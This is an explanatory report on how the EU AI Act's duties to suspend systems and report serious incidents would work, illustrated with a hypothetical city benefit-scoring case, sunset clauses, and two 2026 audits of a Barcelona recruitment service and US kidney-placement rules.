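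The duty to suspend is in the fifth paragraph of *Article 26*, as reproduced online by the European Commission. It applies when a deployer has "reason to consider" that using the system according to its instructions may create a risk. The Act's definition of risk, taken from product safety law, is the potential to harm health, safety or fundamental rights beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose. The deployer therefore needs grounds for suspicion but not proof. By this standard, Australia's employment department could hardly have waited almost four months to act after its lawyers' draft advice.

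Article 26 does not require a fallback or set a condition for restarting the system. Its duty to suspend use also may not cover some failures in the workflow. For example, the provider's instructions might require a caseworker to check every recommended refusal, and the city might drop the check to save money. The city would then breach its duty to follow the instructions, but the duty to suspend would not clearly apply because the risk comes from use against the instructions. HMRC's removal of the payroll check was a change of this kind.

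### What applies now and what the EU postponed

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Most of the bans, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI, which the 2026 amendment softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as benefits, credit, recruitment and policing |
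| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The EU postponed the part of the Act that covers the deployer's duties, human oversight, logging and the fundamental-rights assessment, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Without the delay, companies would have had to show compliance before the benchmarks were finished, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*.

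The provider's duty to report serious incidents is formally in force but probably binds nobody yet. The amendment left the Act's general starting date unchanged, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms. The online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu therefore dates the provider's duty from 2 August 2026 (*Article 73*) and gives the two later dates for the deployer (*Article 26*). But only providers of high-risk systems have to report, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

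Under this exemption, if a bank's credit model is on the market in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the bank never has to comply and the provider may keep selling copies. A benefit agency has until August 2030 to comply. The exemption protects unaltered systems, although drift or a new law can make them harmful.

### Serious incidents and reporting deadlines

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of the results in this table.

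| Result | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| A person dies | 10 days |
| A person's health suffers serious harm | 15 days |
| Critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible | 2 days |
| Someone breaches duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights" | 15 days |
| Property or the environment suffers serious harm | 15 days |

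The limit is also two days if a serious incident is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful conduct that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A credit score used in three countries might cause one, though a city's benefit system is very unlikely to. These limits are maximums, since the provider must report immediately once it has established a likely causal link between the system and the incident. It may send an incomplete report first.

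The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets the Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but the draft is still the latest version available, and it has blanks where the Commission meant to add examples.

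Under the draft, a system is a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it, even if a person made a decision in between. In one of the Commission's examples, a lender refuses a loan because a credit score wrongly marks the applicant as unreliable. In another, software rates a patient as low-risk and the doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to find. Harm from a city's system could therefore still meet the definition if a caseworker had signed the decision.

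The draft excludes harm that results from unexpected use or unexpected errors by staff, but includes harm from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A caseworker who approves every recommendation without reading the file is misusing the system, and the provider should have foreseen this because automation bias is well known.

It is less clear whether an ordinary error counts. The draft lists "misclassifications" among its examples of incidents and malfunctions, but defines a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as well as the provider stated. A model that wrongly flags 2% of eligible people performs as stated if its provider gave that error rate, even though that rate meant 1,980 wrong flags a month in the invented benefit check.

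Many organisations will have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already cover the rest, as with medical devices. The draft applies the same principle to much of the energy, water and transport sectors, so the two-day reporting limit for infrastructure may rarely apply.

### A wrongly refused benefit

In a hypothetical case, a city buys a system in 2028 that scores applications for a housing allowance and recommends refusals. A caseworker signs each decision. The model has learned from old fraud cases to associate different spellings of a person's name across records with hidden income. Many honest applicants have such differences in their records because an official transcribed their names from Arabic or Ukrainian.

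| Date in 2029 | What happens | What the text leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March | A refused applicant complains | Whether one complaint is "reason to consider" that there is a risk |
| 12 March | An appeals officer grants her the allowance and remembers two similar cases | Whether anyone must look for a pattern |
| 20 March | The city re-examines 120 refusals and finds far more errors among people with varied spellings | Whether the risk is beyond what is acceptable, and whether this is a serious incident |
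| 20 March | The city suspends the system and informs the supplier and the authority | Whether it may suspend only part of the system |
| 4 April at the latest | The supplier reports to the authority | Whether the 15 days began with the city's message or after the supplier had checked it |
| 11 April at the latest | The authority takes measures, within seven days of the report | Which measures are appropriate |
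| June | The supplier delivers a corrected model and the city restarts | What the city must show first, and what happens to earlier refusals |

Every system makes mistakes, so a single complaint is weak evidence, but it is a good reason to check other cases. The city could have written an incident trigger for this. For example, two successful appeals with the same cause within a month could require a manager to re-examine a sample of cases within a week.

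Suppose that in six months the city has refused 900 people on the system's recommendation, including 200 with varied spellings. It samples 60 refusals from this group and 60 from the rest, and finds that 24 (40%) of the first sample and 6 (10%) of the second were wrong. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand. The city now has reason to suspend the system. If the samples are typical, it has wrongly refused about 80 people with varied spellings and 70 others.

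The Act may apply differently to these two groups. A wrong refusal breaks national welfare law, but it is a serious incident only if it also breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. EU law forbids discrimination by ethnic origin in social protection, so the first group's refusals may well qualify. The other 70 people lost the same allowance through scattered errors that may not breach any EU law.

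The draft also counts only breaches that interfere significantly with rights "on a large scale", and gives no number. The 80 people affected in one city could be part of a total of about 2,400 if the supplier has sold the same system to 30 similar cities. Only the supplier can see that total, so the city should send the supplier its findings even if it thinks its own case is too small.

The city must inform the supplier "immediately", which under the draft means within 24 hours of identifying a serious incident. If the supplier does not answer within another 24 hours, the city takes over the supplier's duties, including the report to the authority.

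Article 26 refers to suspending "the use of that system". The city might prefer to suspend it only for people whose names have varied spellings and have caseworkers decide those cases by hand. This would keep the workload small, but the people the system has wronged would wait longer than everyone else. Suspending the whole system avoids this and follows the safer reading of the text.

The supplier must tell the authority before making any change to the model, including a repair, that could make the cause harder to establish later. The city should also stop deleting logs. If it keeps them for only the minimum six months, it could lose the records of the earliest refusals during the investigation.

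Correcting the model does not reverse earlier refusals of the allowance, and Article 26 does not require the city to reopen them, so any duty to do so depends on national law. Article 26 also does not set a test for restarting the system. The city could run the corrected model on the 120 re-examined cases and restart only if the error rates of the two groups are close. It would also need to test the model on new cases, because the supplier may have used those 120 to correct it.

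### Where fixed rules end and AI begins

These duties apply only to AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as one that works with some autonomy and "infers" from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, excludes systems that only carry out operations under rules written entirely by people.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system exclude basic data processing, such as sorting or filtering records by set criteria, and very simple predictions, such as using a past average as a forecast. They include some systems with hand-written rules, such as expert systems, which draw conclusions from specialists' knowledge stored as facts and rules. The 2026 amendment's list of AI technologies also includes "expert and knowledge-based systems".

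A program that refuses everyone with an income above €2,000 a month is therefore outside the Act. Fixed tests like those in HMRC's matching of travel records and Australia's penalty software would almost certainly be outside it too, even if the UK and Australia were in the EU. A program that combines 400 rules about income, residence and family to recommend a decision is harder to classify. Avola, the Dutch welfare tool that encodes legal rules, is similarly hard to classify.

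The distinction makes sense for dangers that come from learning, since nobody wrote down the link between spelling and fraud. But if a city official had written a rule to refuse anyone with two spellings, the same people would have lost their allowance, and the Act would not have required the city to report it or suspend the software. Discrimination and data protection law would still have applied.

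A provider can also decide that an AI system used for a listed purpose is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document the decision and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, according to Cooley, but Parliament and the member states refused. Outsiders will at least be able to see which systems providers have judged not to be high-risk, as they can with many of the American agencies' decisions.

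### Vague thresholds and reasons not to look

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad criticism from industry that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, which makes it hard to set up reporting procedures. The draft guidance helps with indirect causes, but it replaces one vague term with another when it introduces "large scale". The Commission justifies a high threshold on the grounds that authorities could otherwise receive too many reports that need no action. The authorities could still publish a numerical threshold for each kind of decision. A single threshold for all sectors would work badly, since 80 wrongly refused allowances are not comparable to 80 wrongly refused cancer treatments.

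A deployer may also lack the data to notice harm. The city could compare spellings because names are in its files, but it may not record ethnic origin. Refused applicants cannot easily tell that their refusals are part of a pattern either. If one in ten of the 80 complains, the city gets roughly one complaint every three weeks, and each may go to a different officer.

There are partial remedies. The provider can combine complaints from all its customers, and 30 cities would together produce more than one complaint a day. The 2026 amendment lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect bias, though it doesn't oblige them to. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

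The Act may even give deployers an incentive not to check their systems. A city that samples its refusals may have to suspend its system, while a neighbour that uses the same software without sampling has no "reason to consider" the system a risk, and so no duty to suspend it. The duty to monitor should prevent this, but deployers monitor on the basis of the provider's instructions, and a provider has little commercial interest in writing instructions that uncover faults in its product. Each member state also decides how far its public bodies can be fined.

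The best reply is that one careful deployer can be enough. Once a city has reported the fault, the provider must correct the system and inform its other customers, who then have reason to suspend it too. This works only if somebody first checks a random sample of refusals. An authority could make that more likely by expecting every provider's instructions to include such a check at regular intervals.

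### Sunset clauses

An incident trigger works only if somebody notices the condition that sets it off, so a system stays in use when there is no evidence about it. A sunset clause ends a system's use after a set period unless an evaluation justifies keeping it. Under such a clause, the neighbouring city that never sampled its refusals would have to do so before the end date or stop using the software.

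A sunset clause is much too slow to replace a trigger. If the faulty model wrongly refuses ten extra people a month and the fault can begin at any time in a two-year period, it will run for a year on average and affect 120 people. A shorter period reduces this harm but requires more evaluations. Let *E* be the cost of an evaluation, *f* the number of unnoticed faults expected per month, and *h* the harm per month from a fault. If faults are rare and each evaluation finds them, the total cost is lowest when the period in months is about

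√(2 × *E* / (*f* × *h*))

If an evaluation costs €60,000, an unnoticed fault occurs once every five years and each fault causes €20,000 of harm a month, the best interval between evaluations is about 19 months. If good triggers catch half of these faults early, the best interval rises to about 27 months.

The evaluation can also become a formality, especially if the agency has dismissed the staff who could do the work without the software. Officials will then renew a poor system because they have no fallback. An agency therefore has to plan the fallback well before the end date.

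The Act has no general sunset clause. The nearest equivalent is the certificate that some systems need from an outside assessor, which expires after at most four or five years unless a new assessment extends it. Among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, currently need an outside assessor, so benefit software has no expiry date. A city can still set one, because its fundamental-rights assessment must state how long it intends to use the system. The city could specify two years, name the official who will decide on renewal, and require a new sample of refusals three months before the end.

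## Two audits that followed decisions from start to finish

A city that has to justify keeping its benefit software needs someone to examine past decisions, and that person can use only the records that staff and software have kept. One academic framework lists the records an organisation should keep at each stage, and another sets out the steps of an internal audit before launch. Two studies from 2026, one on job seekers in Barcelona and the other on donated kidneys in the United States, show how much an audit can establish from existing records.

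### The records each stage should leave

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) borrows its approach from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally examines whether the process was proper, for example whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. It usually doesn't judge whether the outcome was right. A judge can often assess the process without understanding the model, by looking at which factors the designers chose, which data went in and how the official used the result.

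The framework divides an automated decision into four stages and twelve steps.

| Stage | Steps | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition, impact assessment, procurement | The reason for the system, the risks found, the supplier's contract |
| Model building | Data collection, pre-processing, training, testing | The origin of the data, how staff filled gaps, how they defined fairness |
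| Decision-making | Deployment, use, consequences | Staff training, inputs and outputs, what the reviewer did, the letter sent |
| Investigation | Audit, disclosure | Findings and repairs, what the organisation released and to whom |

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the official procedure. In the invented benefit check, a log of when caseworkers open each file would show that they clear some flags without opening the files, which a hazard analysis based on the procedure could miss. But Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording everything, because too many records overwhelm the people who have to read them and can expose private information. They leave the format of the records to later guidance.

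### An audit before launch

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, most of them at Google, designed an audit for a company's own staff to carry out while a product is in development. It has five stages:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors establish what the product is for and which principles the company has promised to follow. They write an ethical review and a social impact assessment.
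2. **Mapping.** They identify and interview the people building the product, and start a list of ways it could fail and what would follow.
3. **Artifact collection.** They check that the product team's documents exist, including a description of the training data and a "model card" on the model's intended use and performance.
4. **Testing.** They try to make the system fail, and rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
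5. **Reflection.** They compare the results with the principles, agree on repairs with the engineers and write a report. The company may then launch the product, delay it or give it up.

Both worked examples are hypothetical. One is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The audit finds that it may exclude autistic people and people from cultures where smiling for a photo is less common. The company could launch it after retraining the model, with the function off until a customer agrees to it on the screen. The other is a tool that screens reports of child abuse, which the company might cancel because a false alarm may separate a family and a missed case may lead to a child's death.

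Raji and colleagues leave open how large a gap between groups is acceptable and how a company should choose which systems to audit. They also acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine.

Since then, other researchers have built on both frameworks. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that a single record, made when the organisation issues a decision, should be enough for a reader to understand it. Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, specifies six groups of information to store for each decision, including whether a person overrode the software. He concedes that such a record cannot show whether the person thought about the case or just clicked. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) adapts the second and third stages of the Raji framework for outsiders who have part of the social network's code but no engineers to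 ask. Its auditors listed the points beyond which they could not trace the code.

There is less evidence that the frameworks are used routinely. Davis, Martin and Moon's *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed 58 works published up to 2024 on audits that cover more than the model. Almost two-thirds proposed a method instead of applying an existing one. Companies may have done more than this suggests, since most AI audits are internal and their results are not always public (*Can AI be Auditable?*, 2025).

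### Barcelona's employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds job candidates for employers. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited this service for the auditing firm Eticas.ai with the agency's cooperation. The data covered September 2017 to September 2022 and contained about 497,000 entries, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

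She mapped the risks at seven stages but could not measure all seven separately. The data mostly show a candidate's status, such as registered, matched, shortlisted or hired.

| Stage | What the data show | What nobody recorded or shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Employer sends a vacancy | Sector, salary, hours | Any check of the wording for bias |
| 2. Agency assigns an analyst | Nothing | How analysts' decisions compare |
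| 3. Analyst chooses search terms | Nothing | The terms |
| 4. TalentClue searches | Nothing | The matching logic and the filters used |
| 5. TalentClue returns profiles | Who was matched | Who was left out |
| 6. Analyst makes a shortlist | Who was shortlisted or discarded | The reasons |
| 7. Employer chooses | Some referrals and hires | Systematic results |

Her main measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. European and Spanish law set no such threshold.

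Overall, the service looks fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies that women were hired at about 0.93 times the rate of men. Shortlisting rates look different when broken down by type of job.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
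| Above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

The effect of the steps after the platform's search is clearest in particular sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so a matched woman was less than half as likely as a matched man to be shortlisted. In healthcare, women's share rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, and men's ratio fell below 0.80, to about 0.78. Women's share fell significantly in three other sectors and did not change significantly in the remaining 15.

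An audit of the platform's matches alone would have found the 27.0% figure but missed the later drop. The drop does not prove that the analysts were biased. TalentClue can rank its results, and if analysts mainly read the top of the list, the ranking may have caused the drop. The data also contain no qualifications or work experience. Some of the disparity arose before shortlisting, since the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary €1,147 lower than those matched to men.

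Galdón-Clavell argues that a "model-output audit" would have compared the registered and hired shares and called the system fair. This comparison already includes the choices of analysts and employers, so it doesn't really test the model. The example shows the danger of averaging as much as the danger of ignoring people's decisions. An auditor could have found the 0.76 by splitting the shortlisting rates by working hours, without mapping seven stages. Testing the platform itself would have meant comparing the profiles it returned with those it left out, which was impossible because nobody kept a record of the profiles left out.

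The finding of overall parity is also weaker than it looks, because the agency does not systematically collect results from employers. With so many registered candidates, a gap of 1.7 percentage points can be statistically insignificant only if there were fewer than about 3,300 recorded hires.

Some findings on smaller groups need even more caution. Non-binary candidates account for only 285 entries, of which 10 led to a shortlist. For candidates from outside the EU, the paper reports a group size of 242 and a rate of 0.077% forwarded to employers. That is less than one person, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

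The data include no candidates aged 55 and over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell found this gap by comparing the candidates with labour statistics. Selection rates could not have revealed it, because they are calculated only for people in the data. The service may have failed to reach older candidates, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

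The difference between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Part of that drop reflects the fall in the overall rate, which halved from about 18% to 9%. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of the lower rate to the higher still rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies need continuous monitoring as well as occasional audits. Her firm has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the figures support it, since audits in 2017 and 2022 would have given opposite results.

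Neither she nor the agency could obtain TalentClue's matching logic or the results of any fairness tests. Cobbe and colleagues recommend securing a right to such information when buying a system. The agency could have filled other gaps itself. For example, TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and a simple log would have shown whether they did.

Galdón-Clavell recommends recording search terms, standardising job titles and demanding access from suppliers, but reports no changes by the agency. The EU research project that funded the audit has since published an auditing framework and a protocol for monitoring recruitment systems while they are in use, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Project “FINDHR”*.

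### Rules for placing donated kidneys

The Barcelona audit examined decisions already taken, but in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) audited a system's rules before anyone used the system.

When an American donor's kidney becomes available, the organisation placing it offers it to patients in the order of a ranked list. Hospitals may refuse on a patient's behalf, and the kidney deteriorates while it waits to be accepted. Almost 30% of the kidneys recovered in 2023 were never transplanted. The organisation can go outside the list to place a kidney faster, but this passes over patients with higher priority.

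The researchers built software that recommends when to skip the list. It estimates the probability *p* that someone in the first 100 places will accept the kidney. The researchers set a penalty of 1 for leaving a hard-to-place kidney on the list and 0.5 for skipping the list needlessly. The expected penalty is then 1 − *p* for following the list and 0.5 × *p* for skipping it. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3, so the software recommends following the list when *p* is higher and skipping it when *p* is lower.

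The software uses two models made of readable rules, such as "donor risk score above 90.5 and little scarring". Each rule comes with a 99% confidence interval for the share of such kidneys that were accepted early. A model makes a recommendation if the whole interval is above or below 2/3; otherwise it abstains. The software resolves a case when both models make the same recommendation or when only one makes a recommendation. It defers the case to a person when both abstain or they disagree.

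| Result for 21,574 test kidneys | Kidneys | Recommendation matched what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Both models agreed | 17,121 | 85% |
| Only one decided | 3,060 | 58% |
| Deferred | 1,393 | 70%, with a more complex model in place of a person |

The software was wrong most often on the cases that only one model decided, and it resolved those itself. This happened because a narrow interval gives certainty about a group's average, not about one kidney. For one rule, the interval runs from 50% to 66%, entirely below 2/3, so the software recommends skipping the list, although at least half of these kidneys probably found an early taker. With the penalties chosen for each kind of error, skipping is the better choice on average, but it will often be wrong. A stricter version that deferred all 3,060 cases decided by only one model would have referred about 21% of kidneys to people for a decision,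 instead of 6%.

### The hypothetical audit policy

Checking 113 rules takes much less work than checking 21,574 kidneys. The researchers had OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent running on a GPT-6 model, check the rules against 20 research papers and guidance documents that it selected. Codex proposed keeping the recommendation of 62 rules (decide), sending 43 to physicians (defer) and considering the opposite recommendation for eight (deviate).

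In all eight of those cases, the software would skip the list and the agent suggested staying on it. Six of the cases involve donors with high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. Hospitals have often refused kidneys from such donors, but recent studies suggest that the injury does not necessarily make the transplant fail sooner.

This is a good reason for hospitals to accept more of these kidneys, but a weak reason to reverse the rule. The software predicts whether hospitals will accept a kidney, and new research does not help a patient if hospitals keep refusing. Under one of the eight rules, hospitals accepted between 16% and 53% of the kidneys early. Skipping the list might save healthy kidneys that hospitals tend to refuse.

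To estimate how much automation would survive the audit, the researchers applied a hypothetical policy to the 20,181 resolved kidneys:

1. A rule marked "decide" keeps its recommendation, one marked "deviate" gives the opposite, and one marked "defer" gives none.
2. Only rules from a model that decided the case count. In the model with overlapping rules, all those that apply must still agree.
3. A kidney stays eligible for automation if at least one model still gives a recommendation and the two do not conflict.

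Under this policy, 17,471 kidneys (87%) stayed eligible. People would decide on the other 2,710 kidneys, in 13 cases because the models now conflicted and in the rest because no usable recommendation remained.

The policy is lenient because one approved rule can outweigh a doubtful one. In the test data, 5,802 kidneys match at least one rule marked "defer". If one such match were enough to send a kidney to a person, at least 4,400 of the resolved cases would be deferred instead of 2,710. The agent was also lenient, as the researchers had encouraged it to be permissive in keeping or reversing rules, and it judged most rules in groups instead of writing a reason for each. No clinicians took part in the audit, so the 87% illustrates how such a policy would work but is weak evidence of how many cases are safe to automate.

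### Deferring a case and suspending a system

Deferral sends one case to a person while the software continues with the rest. Suspension sends every case to the fallback, which here would be today's practice of staff deciding when to leave the list. The study's data contain about 61 kidneys a day. After the audit, people would decide about 12, but during a suspension they would have to decide all 61. An organisation staffed for 12 a day may therefore be unable to suspend the software safely.

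Referring every case under a rule to physicians is between the two, since it stops the software for one kind of kidney. Amsterdam or HMRC could have done the same for a group of applicants whose data were unreliable.

Deferral cannot replace an incident trigger, because it relies on the software to identify its own doubtful cases. Suppose a rule has an interval of 68% to 76%, but hospitals become more cautious and the true share drops to 58%. The software should now recommend skipping the list, but because it still uses the old interval, it keeps recommending the list and defers nothing. Somebody has to compare recent results with the intervals and stop the rule when the results no longer fit. Such drift is realistic, since the share of kidneys with an early taker fell from 72% in 2016–2019 to 58% in 2023–2025.

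### What past records cannot show

Past records show only what happened to a kidney under the choice someone made. Pollack and colleagues wanted to study the ordinary list, so they removed donors whose records showed signs of out-of-sequence placement. Their data therefore contain almost no evidence about what happens when someone follows the advice to skip the list.

The software flagged 1,920 of 2,738 discarded kidneys (70%) that had not been in the highest-risk category. The researchers extrapolate that it could have flagged about 3,700 of all kidneys discarded in 2023. Some of those might have been transplanted, but others might have been discarded anyway, and the study cannot show how many. It also does not determine who would receive a kidney that leaves the list, so it cannot show whether this would be fair to the patients passed over.

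The test kidneys came from the same years as the training data, so the results do not show how well the software would work on kidneys from later years. A silent trial on new kidneys could test this. Another model played the part of the human reviewers, so nobody knows how long real staff would take or how often they would just agree with the software. Hospitals and placement organisations would have to try skipping the list under supervision to find out whether it saves kidneys.

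### What an audit needs to change anything

Outsiders can sometimes test a product without permission. In the *Gender Shades* study of 2018, two researchers ran photographs through commercial face-analysis systems and found that IBM's misclassified the gender of about 35% of darker-skinned women, compared with 1% of lighter-skinned men. *Can AI be Auditable?* counts this among the audits that led to improvements. A workflow that includes analysts and employers is much harder to test from outside. *Access Denied* (2025) describes two audits in which cooperation allowed the researchers to find faults and correct them. One examined a Danish model for predicting long-term unemployment, and the other examined a hospital's model for assigning patients to health programmes.

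Access is of limited use without criteria for judging the results. Galdón-Clavell took hers from American guidelines, and the kidney study's agent made up its own after reading the rules. If Barcelona adopted the 0.80 limit, medium-salary jobs would fail at 0.79 and high-salary jobs would pass at 0.83. The city should therefore decide before the next audit what it must do in response to each result.

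Auditors from outside a company often lack access, while its employees can see everything but depend on the company. The National Audit Office largely avoided this problem in its work on Child Benefit, because it is outside HMRC but could examine HMRC's records. In AI auditing the roles are less clear. Davis and colleagues found that developers took part in 47% of the audits they reviewed, and that fewer than half of the publications used the word "auditor".

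Only four of the 58 publications assessed oversight, which includes who has the authority to order a remedy. Cobbe and colleagues accept that good records achieve little unless someone can act on them. Barcelona Activa could make one manager responsible for acting on them. If any large group's ratio fell below 0.80 for a quarter, the manager would have to review a sample of shortlists within a month, publish the result and stop the use of any search filter that had caused the gap.
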